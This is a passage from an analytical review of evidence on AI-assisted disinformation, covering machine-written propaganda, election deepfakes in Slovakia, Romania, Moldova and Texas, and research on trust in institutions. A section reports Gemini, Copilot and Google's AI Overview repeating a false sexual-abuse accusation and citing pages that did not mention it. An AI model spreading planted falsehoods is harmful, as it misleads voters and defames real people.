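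The model probably increased the site's output by giving it more material to use, since copying and pasting was already quick. The model could translate Russian articles into English and add the desired slant to mainstream ones, whereas the old method needed articles that already had that slant.

The subjects of the articles also changed. A classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 on how well a description fitted it, and the table compares the average scores for June and October 2023.

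| Description | June, before the model | October, with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The war between Israel and Hamas began in October, but coverage of guns and crime still rose after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted this change, or it may have been a side effect of using different sources.

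The paper's main measure of breadth is less convincing. It uses a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and scores how evenly the article is spread across them. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%. But this measures variety within articles, not across the site. A site that gave all 28 topics equal space would score zero if each article covered only one. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site became broader.

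Wack and colleagues tested persuasion by showing 880 American adults articles about the Russian invasion of Ukraine, drawn from ten written before the switch and ten written after it. Readers of either set agreed with an article's main claim substantially more than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

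Professional writers at other outlets wrote the older articles, so it is fairly impressive that an early model matched them. But the result rests on only ten articles from each period. The analysis allowed for differences between readers but apparently not between articles, so a different ten might have done better or worse. At most, the study shows that the operators produced more articles without an obvious loss of quality, not that AI made their propaganda more persuasive.

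The site's greatest known success also seems to have owed little to the model. DC Weekly helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. The best-known one claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe these stories as carefully crafted and think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine, so the model probably contributed indirectly. After the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, similar sites soon appeared under the names of other American cities.

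### How much disinformation is machine-written

Case studies cannot show how common machine-written disinformation is. In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by running two detectors, trained on different texts, on professionally fact-checked social media posts in many languages. They counted a post as machine-written only if one detector rated it as certainly machine-written and the other did not rate it as certainly human-written.

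The detectors flagged 0.93% of the posts from 2021, 1.85% of those from 2023 and 2.15% of those from early 2024. These percentages are not yet estimates of how many posts were machine-written, because detectors make mistakes. In a test on social media posts of known origin, the same method wrongly flagged 1.08% of the human-written posts and caught only 49.9% of the machine-written ones. A standard correction takes both errors into account:

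actual share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For 2023 this gives (1.85 − 1.08) ÷ (49.9 − 1.08), or about 1.6%, and for early 2024 about 2.2%. For 2021 the result is slightly below zero, so false alarms alone could explain every flagged post.

Macko and colleagues conclude that a machine wrote or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts. Their figure is close to the corrected one, but their reasoning is doubtful. They rely on tests in which at least 93% of flagged texts were machine-written. But at least half of all the texts in those tests were machine-written, which made a flag more likely to be correct. If 1,600 of 100,000 real posts were machine-written, the detectors would catch about 800 of them and wrongly flag about 1,060 human ones, so most of the flagged posts would be by people. The method may be adequate for estimating a total, but it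 would be unfair to use it to accuse any particular author.

The upward trend in the share of machine-written posts is more reliable than the estimated level. Each year from 2021 to 2023 had about 25,000 posts, too many for chance to explain a doubling, and the sharpest rise came after the release of ChatGPT. The level depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which ranged from 0.25% to 5.8% across the five test collections. At 5.8%, false alarms alone could account for even the 2024 figure. One detector wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, so the researchers ignored its high-confidence detections in those languages. Similar errors might explain part of the high rates they found in Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%).

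Macko and colleagues also acknowledge that their results do not show significantly heavier use of language models for disinformation than for legitimate writing. The detectors flagged as machine-written 1.36% of the posts that fact-checkers had rated false and 0.76% of those rated true, but the second figure is only six posts out of 786. In a separate collection of news articles about American elections, they flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones.

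The share has probably risen a good deal since early 2024, but a new count would still not show whether anyone tailored the posts, intended to deceive or persuaded a reader. A detector may flag a post because its author used a model to translate it or fix the grammar.

### Whether superhuman persuasion should be visible by now

The laboratory results seem to imply larger effects than anyone has observed outside the laboratory. Any government or political campaign can now use AI systems like those that out-persuaded champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Tadepalli argues that we would see the effects of this ability if it carried over to real life, and that we do not see them.

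Part of Tadepalli's evidence is the poor record of influence operations. OpenAI's first report on them, from 2024, covered five, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. He also points to the 2026 midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got a reply from 1.7% of them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China, but Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

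His explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because participants volunteer their attention, read long messages and trust the AI by default. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI's advantage probably does not extend outside the lab, but is less sure how persuasive current systems are. Linch counts seizing attention and building relationships as parts of persuasion. On that definition, the experiments tested only one part of it, so there is less of a puzzle to explain.

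Tadepalli's evidence is uneven. The five operations are more than two years old, and the Burke Institute has since reached Category Three, although the newer cases mostly support him. His polling argument is weak because AI-generated advertisements differ from conversations with a persuasive chatbot, and the polls could have been wrong for many other reasons. Republicans might also have done worse without the advertisements. Experience is weak evidence too, because someone persuaded by a fake account would not know that the account was fake.

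One reply to Tadepalli, which has some support, is that the best operations stay hidden. OpenAI discovered the Burke Institute only because its operators used ChatGPT, and it reports that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" favours Chinese open-weight models on local machines. The threat reports may therefore describe the careless operations. The undisclosed accounts on Reddit also ran for four months without a user saying they suspected AI. But secrecy explains missing operators more easily than missing effects. If a covert campaign had swayed millions of people, surveys should have picked up a change that nobody could otherwise explain. If sceptics accept secrecy as the explanation whenever evidence is missing, no evidence could ever count against the threat.

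The limited success of real influence operations may be a poor guide to what a skilled operator could achieve, because operators do not appear to have tried the method that works in experiments. The strongest laboratory results come from long conversations with the newest models. The operators in OpenAI's 2026 reports mostly ordered short comments, cartoons and logos. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable families of models. However, chatbots have been widely available since 2022, so operators could have attempted long conversations with voters. They may have stuck to posts because few strangers will talk to them. The 1.7% reply rate suggests this, as does the low response that Chen, Kalla and colleagues got when they advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms.

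AI persuasion may also be happening already but be too weak to notice. Even with random assignment, Velez and colleagues could barely distinguish the effect of their hidden instruction from zero. They estimated a shift of about 1 percentage point. Outside an experiment, a shift that small would be undetectable within a 4-point polling error, and without a control group analysts could not separate it from the effects of the economy, the candidates or the news.

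Anyone who makes this reply concedes a lot, however, because people usually mean a larger effect when they talk about superhuman persuasion. Tadepalli gives good reason to doubt that AI can already change the opinions of whole electorates, but little reason to doubt that it shifts a few thousand votes. He also deliberately leaves out AI that controls what a platform recommends. To detect the smaller effects, a platform would have to survey users who saw an operation's posts and similar users who, by chance, did not, and compare what the two groups believed.

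## Case reports from elections

A case report can establish that somebody circulated a falsehood during a campaign, and sometimes who did it and how widely it spread, but seldom that it changed the result, because nobody can rerun the election without it. A narrow margin makes this harder, because if only 2,000 votes separate two candidates, either a rainstorm or a forged recording could have decided the outcome. The best-known cases are also a skewed sample, since journalists have little reason to revisit an election in which a fake appeared and the favourite won anyway.

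### Four routes to harm

Persuading people to vote differently is only one way to harm an election. If Nether Wick were choosing a new council, the false claim about the library chairs might win over some voters.

A false message that the polling station has moved can keep voters at home without changing their opinions. Each voter who stays home changes the margin by one vote, half as much as a voter who switches sides. The sender has to know which residents support the other side, so this method depends more on targeting than on persuasion.

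If a forged recording of a candidate is released the night before the vote, the candidate has no time to respond. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the persuasion they measured had faded within months, but the effect of a forgery released that late needs to last only until the polls close.

After the vote, someone can claim that the town clerk threw ballots away. This discredits the count without changing any votes, and the losing side's supporters are probably the most willing to believe it. An operator can start preparing the claim months in advance.

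### Slovakia, 2023

Slovaks elected a new parliament on 30 September 2023. Two days earlier, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. The recording spread on Facebook and Telegram during the 48 hours before the vote, when Slovak law restricts campaigning and election coverage. At the time, Meta's rule against manipulated media covered video but not audio.

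Progressive Slovakia won 18.0% of the vote and lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, which won 22.9%. Most polls from before the recording already had Smer slightly ahead. The gap between the count and the exit polls, which had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, reflects polling error. Some commentators took it as evidence that the recording had swung the election, but exit polls question people who have already voted, so they would have included any votes the recording had changed.

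In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), de Nadal and Jančárik argue that commentators gave the recording too much weight and neglected both Slovaks' low trust in institutions and the role of politicians who spread disinformation themselves. This seems right, although it doesn't rule out a small effect. The recording was a late smear that also discredited the vote count in advance. It was made with an AI voice generator, and investigators did not document that a language model had written the script. It was not personalised, since everyone heard the same recording.

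### New Hampshire, 2024

The clearest attempt to keep voters at home was a series of telephone calls two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary in January 2024. A cloned voice of President Joe Biden told people to save their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting then. Estimates of the number of calls range from 5,000 to 25,000. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the recording and said he wanted to warn the public about AI. The man who made it said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

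Biden won the primary easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025. The calls targeted likely primary voters, but they all heard the same message, and there is no record that an LLM wrote it.

### Romania, 2024

A Romanian court annulled a presidential election largely because of activity on social media. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with 22.9% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Elena Lasconi came second, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

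The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified summaries from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff, the court annulled the whole election.

The summaries described a TikTok campaign in which about 25,000 accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 dated from 2016 and had been almost silent until then. One user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. Influencers had described an ideal president under shared hashtags without labelling the videos as political advertising. The services counted more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems, but the court did not find that anyone had altered votes. The services described Romania as a target of Russian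 hybrid operations, though they did not trace the TikTok money to Moscow in the published pages.

The court ruled that undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI had distorted voters' choices and equality of opportunity between candidates. It did not identify any text written by a language model. Campaigns can use paid influencers and coordinated accounts without an LLM or personal data. TikTok's ordinary ranking system chooses videos for each user, but the summaries did not describe messages tailored to individual voters.

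The dispute is largely about whether a court must show that a violation changed the result. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. The TikTok campaign would have put Georgescu in the runoff only if it won him roughly one in six of his votes, or somewhat fewer if it took them from his two closest rivals. That is far more than the field experiments on persuasion would predict. But those experiments tried to change opinions on policy, and a little-known candidate may gain much more from becoming known.

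Romanian election law allows the court to annul a vote because of fraud that could have changed who reached the runoff. The court relied instead on its constitutional duty to supervise presidential elections, so it did not have to show such an effect.

Defenders of the annulment say that hidden campaign money is a serious breach whether or not it worked, and that letting the runoff go ahead could have given the presidency to someone who had gained from it. The new election also returned the decision to the voters.

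Critics, including Lasconi, who lost her own place in the runoff, objected that the court had acted on its own initiative four days after confirming the result. They also objected that it had relied on intelligence that Georgescu had no real opportunity to challenge. In a general review in January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should annul elections on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely solely on classified intelligence. By then the evidence had also become less clear, because the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop had reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, paid for one of the hashtag campaigns that helped Georgescu.

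The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election. In May 2025 George Simion, who had supported him, won 41% in the first round, but Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the runoff with 53.6%. Simion then asked the court to annul the runoff result on the same grounds it had accepted in December, and the court refused.

On this evidence, the annulment is easier to defend as enforcement of campaign finance rules than as protection from disinformation. It cancelled more than nine million valid votes, which did more immediate damage to the electoral process than anyone has shown the TikTok videos did. Whether that damage was justified depends on how far hidden money changed the result, which the court did not try to estimate.

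### Moldova, 2025

The use of LLM text is better documented in Moldova, which held a parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. An undercover BBC reporter joined a network that offered participants about $170 a month to post pro-Russian and anti-government messages on TikTok and Facebook. The organisers taught participants to write posts with ChatGPT, but warned them against using too much AI because the posts had to seem organic. The BBC linked at least 90 TikTok accounts to the network and counted 23 million views since January, in a country of about 2.4 million people. Many of those views were probably repeat views or came from abroad.

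Paid local people used their accounts to post text written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT can't provide a real local identity, but Moldovans posting from real accounts don't have to invent one. The BBC did not report that participants wrote different versions for different readers.

Some of the posts said the government planned to falsify the election. The network also offered to pay for secretly recorded answers to an unofficial opinion poll, whose results could later serve as evidence of fraud. In *Russia's Latest Target*, Maitland and Sadeghi describe other posts falsely claiming that their own company, NewsGuard, which monitors online falsehoods, had uncovered election fraud in Moldova.

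The authorities detained dozens of people over an alleged plan to cause unrest, and the electoral commission excluded two parties over illegal financing shortly before the vote. The governing pro-European party won just over 50% and kept its majority. The operation is therefore unlikely to have had a very large effect on votes, but the party might have done better without it.

Before Armenia's parliamentary election in 2026, NewsGuard counted 31 fake news reports from a pro-Kremlin campaign in one week. It also traced 40% of a Russian operation's claims against Armenia's leader to one self-described journalist.

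### The Talarico video

Early voting for the American midterm elections began in Texas on 19 October 2026. The next day, an account on X posted a video of a man who said he was a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, and accused Talarico of sexual assault. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), the video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. The research company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for videos of fake whistleblowers.

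The accusation was false. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced the real former student, who said he was not the man in the video, Talarico had never abused him, and someone had probably taken pictures from his Facebook page. A detection tool rated the post's two video clips as 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Those scores are weaker evidence than the student's denial, because NewsGuard has found that leading image detectors often label authentic content as fake. The stiff body, mismatched lips and flat voice also suggest that the video was AI-generated.

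Neither Lead Stories nor the Council on Foreign Relations reports that a language model wrote the accusation or that anyone received a personalised version. The operators tailored the story to Talarico by naming a school where he had taught, but they could have found that detail in a newspaper.

Storm-1516 had made almost the same accusation in a 2024 video about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, and had also stolen a former student's identity for it. Many people thought the video was a deepfake, but according to the AI Incident Database, later analysis found that it was an impersonation made without AI, and it reportedly reached millions. AI may have made the 2026 version cheaper to produce, but the method did not depend on it.

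The Talarico video was one of several. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes videos that misused real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes fake celebrities who urged Americans not to vote for Democrats.

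Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said American intelligence had briefed them on a Russian campaign against their party (KSL, *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*). Both had a partisan interest in saying so, but independent researchers also blamed Russia. DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) reports that the federal government was cooperating less with states and companies than before, which probably made a coordinated response harder.

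LLM text is harder to find in these cases. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that in mid-October it was not clear whether foreign operators were using tools such as ChatGPT and Claude against the midterms. The best-documented LLM text of that month was the fake news stories that Iranian operatives wrote with ChatGPT and placed in real outlets, but these were not tied to the American vote.

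Much of the AI content came from domestic campaigns, which put their names on it. CBS News reported that Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an AI-generated advertisement that Talarico said put "words in my mouth". Because the source was known, Talarico could at least respond to Paxton in public.

### What the video did to the race

Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat Texans had elected to the Senate since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). The video therefore did not prevent his victory, but it may have lost him votes, or won him some if people resented the attack.

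A rough calculation suggests that any direct effect was small. The 850,000 views include repeat views, and many came from outside Texas. If 85,000 different Texas voters saw the video and one in twenty switched candidates, that would be 4,250 voters, out of more than 11 million Texans who voted in 2024. Both assumptions are guesses, and the calculation leaves out people who heard the accusation elsewhere.

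Releasing the video two weeks before election day also left time for a rebuttal, which Lead Stories published a day later. But an early voter who saw the video on 20 October and voted that afternoon could not change their ballot after reading the fact-check.

Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University argue that votes may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), they describe tracking 11 earlier Storm-1516 stories about President Zelenskyy's supposed luxury purchases. The stories contained words that people had hardly ever used about him, such as "yacht" or "Cartier". The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained the new word. This share was near zero before a story appeared and averaged about 8% in the week after.

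This is good evidence of reach, because the unusual words make the source of the talk fairly certain. But the count covers only one platform and includes posts that mock or refute a story. The 11 stories were also well documented, which may mean they were more successful than most. Linvill suggests that talk alone can matter, because politicians may mistake what people discuss for what they believe. An operator would then have influence without persuading any voters, though the study did not test whether any politician made that mistake.

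### Chatbots that repeat planted claims

By the morning after the Talarico video appeared, the accusation had spread to AI tools. NewsGuard asked several of them whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms.

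The question was awkward because someone had accused him. An accurate answer would have been that an account using a former student's name had posted an unverified accusation. But AI Overview's citations were irrelevant, which is an error however one reads the question.

The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the failure to a data void, a subject on which reliable information does not yet exist. A chatbot that searches the web in the first hours after a fake appears finds mostly the fake. This explanation fits tests of older falsehoods, which chatbots handled much better. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Every chatbot caught the false premise in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv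 monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

It is less clear whether operators plant stories for chatbots deliberately. In March 2025 NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from Russian propaganda sites. *Russia Is 'Grooming' Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* (Maxwell, 2025) described this as a shift from human readers to AI models. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) reported much less repetition. Only 5% of the chatbot answers in its sample repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, mostly on subjects that better sources had not covered. The studies used different questions, so their rates are not directly comparable. The Council on Foreign Relations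 also thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots by accident.

Legitimate campaigns now openly try to influence chatbots. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a platform from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks language models' output about candidates and recommends ways to change it. A conservative group has published research on which sources the models cite. Foreign operators could also learn how to influence the models.

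The number of voters a planted claim could reach this way depends on which tool repeats it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But in a survey of voters that Xinhua cites, about two in five had received election details through an AI search summary. People see these summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot, and the summaries did worse in the NPR test. A false answer in AI Overview could therefore matter more than the same answer in Gemini. Nobody has published how many people saw the claim about Talarico there, or measured whether they believed it.

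Chatbots can also misdirect voters when nobody has planted false information. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton University, checked chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Bode and Groome report that most chatbots were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

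## Evidence on trust in institutions and obedience to law

The most far-reaching claim about personalised disinformation is that it erodes the public cooperation that courts, tax offices and health departments depend on. On this account, false stories make people trust courts, election bodies and health authorities less. People who distrust an authority feel less obliged to obey it, so more of them break its rules, and officials who meet more resistance enforce the rules less. Researchers have studied these steps separately, and almost entirely with falsehoods written by people rather than language models. No study described here follows people from reading a false story to breaking a law.

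### Why a false story might weaken a law

The European Parliament's *Disinformation and propaganda* (2019), a study led by the legal scholar Judit Bayer, examines disinformation's effects on the rule of law, democracy and fundamental rights together. These effects are legally connected because a democratic law takes its authority from the process that produced it. Voters choose a legislature, which passes laws that courts apply. If organised deception distorts the voters' choice, the resulting laws have a weaker claim to obedience, even if every later step is correct.

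This argument concerns what laws deserve, so it could hold even if everyone still obeyed them. Whether people actually obey less is a psychological question, and the most influential answer comes from the American psychologist Tom Tyler. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and Mentovich (2023) contrast two reasons for following a rule. One is fear of punishment, as when drivers put their phones away because they see a patrol car. The other is legitimacy, the quality of an authority that makes people feel they ought to accept its directives. Legitimacy consists of a felt obligation to obey and of trust and confidence in the authority.

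Fear makes people obey the law only while somebody is watching, and constant threats can weaken their existing willingness to obey. An authority that people see as legitimate needs less enforcement because they police themselves. In an earlier review, *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and the Effective Rule of Law*, Tyler (2003) argued that people are more likely to keep following rules when they "buy into" the decisions behind them.

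If Tyler is right, disinformation could make people less likely to obey a law without changing their opinion of it. A resident may think the local parking rules are sensible and still ignore them after coming to believe that the council is corrupt.

### Whether disinformation lowers trust in elections

In *Online Disinformation Predicts Inaccurate Beliefs About Election Fairness*, Mauk and Grömping (2024) combined opinion surveys covering 82 national elections with experts' ratings of how much disinformation circulated and how clean each election was. Overall, people judged the fairness of their elections reasonably accurately. Where more disinformation circulated, their beliefs were less accurate and more polarised, among supporters of both winners and losers.

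The surveys date from 2010 to 2020, so chatbots played no part. A country with a lot of disinformation may also have a partisan press or a secretive electoral commission, either of which could produce inaccurate beliefs. Inaccurate beliefs can also increase trust, since a dictator can use disinformation to make a rigged election look fair, which would presumably make people more obedient.

In a study of web browsing, *The Effect of Online Misinformation Exposure on False Election Beliefs*, Dahlke and Hancock (2022) followed 1,194 US adults before and after the 2020 presidential election. People who visited misinformation websites were 4.2% more likely to believe that the result was fraudulent, and conservatives who did so were 12.6% more likely. The researchers adjusted for many differences between visitors and non-visitors, but they could not assign people to visit the sites, so some of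 the gap may reflect suspicions that people already had.

Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that most of Donald Trump's supporters saw very little online content about fraud of any kind around the 2020 and 2022 elections. Trump's supporters were also less likely than Joe Biden's to see articles that challenged the fraud claims with evidence. Misinformation websites therefore cannot be the main source of the widespread belief in these claims. Trump is a more obvious source, since he repeated the claim on television and at rallies. This fits the 2021 update of *Disinformation and propaganda*, in which Bayer, Holznagel and colleagues concluded from two years of European cases that disinformation had particularly strong effects when it came from people with high political authority, whom citizens already trusted and listened to.

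In an experiment after the 2018 midterm elections, Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues showed Americans prominent politicians' unsubstantiated claims of voter fraud (*The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, 2023). The claims reduced confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump, but did not reduce support for democracy itself. Corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably restore confidence. In *Electoral Crisis Communications*, 4,987 adults read fraud claims before the 2020 election, along with replies attributed to election officials. None of the replies made them more confident that the election was secure.

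These are good grounds for thinking that ordinary disinformation can lower trust in elections, at least briefly and among people inclined to believe the speaker. The subject of the falsehood probably matters too. The Loop's *What citizens think threatens election integrity* reports that people in Germany and Austria know about digital threats but judge an election mainly by whether votes can be cast and counted securely. A forged story about thrown-away ballots should therefore damage trust more than one about a candidate's private life.

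There is almost no evidence on how LLM-written content affects trust in institutions or obedience to law. The one relevant result comes from *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), in which LLM-assisted warnings about election myths raised people's confidence in elections. This suggests that other texts could lower trust, but the experiment did not test that. None of the experiments described here measured trust in a court after exposure to disinformation, whether written by a person or a model.

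### Dismissing true reports as fake

Disinformation can also protect wrongdoers, because once people know that fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a true report as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults.

Participants learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive. Some then read an invented response in which the politician argued that nobody can tell what is true any more. Others read one in which the politician blamed opponents for spreading lies and appealed to supporters. A control group saw no response.

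When the scandal appeared as text, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 SD and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21 SD. In the first experiment, 44% of the control group said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either response. Support also rose among supporters of the other party. Claiming the scandal was fake worked better than an apology or silence and at least as well as a simple denial. If a simple denial works nearly as well, much of the liar's dividend comes from ordinary lying and owes little to public worry about fakes.

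Video was harder to dismiss, and a gain appeared in only one of four tests when participants could watch the politician speak. That is reassuring, but the result may be dated, because Schiff and colleagues collected their data between February 2021 and November 2022. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the fourth. Voters who have since seen fabricated accusers like the man in the Talarico video may be more willing to believe that a genuine recording is fake.

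The important result for the rule of law may be that general trust in the media did not fall. The politicians still escaped some of the blame, so the liar's dividend can weaken accountability even if disinformation never lowers trust in an institution. A defendant might use the same tactic against a genuine recording in court, but a jury also hears from witnesses and forensic experts, while these participants had only a short text or video clip. The study did not use LLM-written accusations or denials.

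### Whether people who trust less obey less

Surveys regularly find that people who consider the police fair also see them as legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate report breaking fewer laws. It is harder to show that one causes the other. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the research published since their 2017 critical review and still found no good evidence that fair treatment causes compliance. Law-abiding people may have more pleasant dealings with the police, and people who resent authority in general may both distrust the police and break the law.

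*Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* examined which came first among young offenders, seeing the police as fair or seeing them as legitimate. It concluded that it was unclear whether fair treatment makes the police seem more legitimate, but that officers should treat young offenders fairly for other reasons.

Compliance is also hard to measure. In the Chicago survey behind Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law*, interviewers asked 1,575 residents whether they had ever taken inexpensive items from shops without paying, and all of them answered "never". The researchers got more varied answers when they offered finer choices, such as "almost never", but they still relied on people to report their own lawbreaking.

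Nagin and Telep's criticism applies to attempts to raise compliance through better policing. Disinformation would lower trust without any change in how the police behave. None of the studies described here has tested whether that changes how people behave, with LLM content or any other kind. The ethical limits described above constrain the obvious experiment, which would make people distrust an authority and then measure whether they break the law.

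Even if every step is causal, the effect probably shrinks along the way. Suppose that a campaign lowers trust in a health authority by 0.2 SD, that each SD of trust changes people's felt obligation by 0.5 SD, and that each SD of obligation changes their willingness to comply by 0.3 SD:

change in willingness = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03 SD

If 80% of people obeyed a rule beforehand and willingness follows a bell curve, about 79.2% would obey it afterwards. The inputs are invented, apart from the 0.2, which is about the size of the liar's dividend. Most surveys would miss a fall of 0.8 percentage points, but in a country of 10 million adults, about 80,000 more people would break the rule.

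This calculation treats each person separately. Tyler and Mentovich note that community norms also affect compliance, particularly where trust in law is low. If people wear masks because their neighbours do, a small drop in mask-wearing could grow as each person who stops gives others a reason to stop.

### Vaccines, advice and mandates

Health research covers more of these steps than research on any other subject, but much of it concerns advice. People can ignore a recommendation to get vaccinated without breaking the law, whereas a care worker who conceals being unvaccinated breaks it if the law requires a vaccine for the job. Tyler and Mentovich point out that people shouldn't need a sense of duty to do what is good for them, but that suspicion of an authority's motives can still make them reject its advice. Distrust can therefore reduce vaccination without reducing respect for the law.

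*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with about 8,000 adults in Britain and the United States in September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available there. Some participants saw false or misleading posts that had circulated online, and others saw factual ones. Compared with the factual posts, the misinformation lowered the share who said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States. Posts that sounded scientific reduced willingness to accept a vaccine the most.

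That last finding is relevant to language models, which imitate a scientific tone easily. The researchers described above, who instructed chatbots to give false health answers, told them to use that tone. But Loomba and colleagues used posts written by people, showed everyone in a group the same ones, and questioned participants straight afterwards. The trial could not reproduce a real social media platform, as Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, said in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*.

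Stated intentions were also a poor guide to behaviour. Before seeing any posts, about 54% of the British participants said they would definitely accept a vaccine to protect themselves. By the end of 2021, about nine in ten people in Britain aged 12 or over had received a first dose. The vaccines had by then been tested and given to millions, and many hesitant people had changed their minds. A 6-point drop in stated intention in 2020 therefore does not mean that 6% of the population refused a vaccine in 2021.

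The evidence on obedience to binding rules comes mainly from surveys. Tyler and Mentovich cite studies from the United States and Europe in which people who felt obliged to obey the law also reported following COVID-19 rules more closely. In an Australian sample, this sense of duty predicted compliance better than either self-interest or concern about health. Tyler's theory predicts this result, but people who like to think of themselves as dutiful may also exaggerate how carefully they practised social distancing.

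Vaccination records are more reliable. In 2021, Canadian provinces began to require proof of vaccination at restaurants and other public venues. Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of the announcements by using the different dates on which they were made (*COVID-19 vaccination mandates and vaccine uptake*, 2022). Weekly first doses rose by more than 60%. By the end of October, the rules had raised Canada's vaccination rate by up to 5 percentage points. The researchers estimated that similar rules raised the rate by about 8 points in France and 12 in Italy.

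Many people who had not followed the advice to get vaccinated therefore did so in response to a rule, after a year in which vaccine falsehoods had been easy to find. The rule did not oblige anyone to be vaccinated, but it barred unvaccinated people from restaurants, so deterrence explains the response at least as well as legitimacy does. The records can't show how many of the remaining refusals were due to disinformation.

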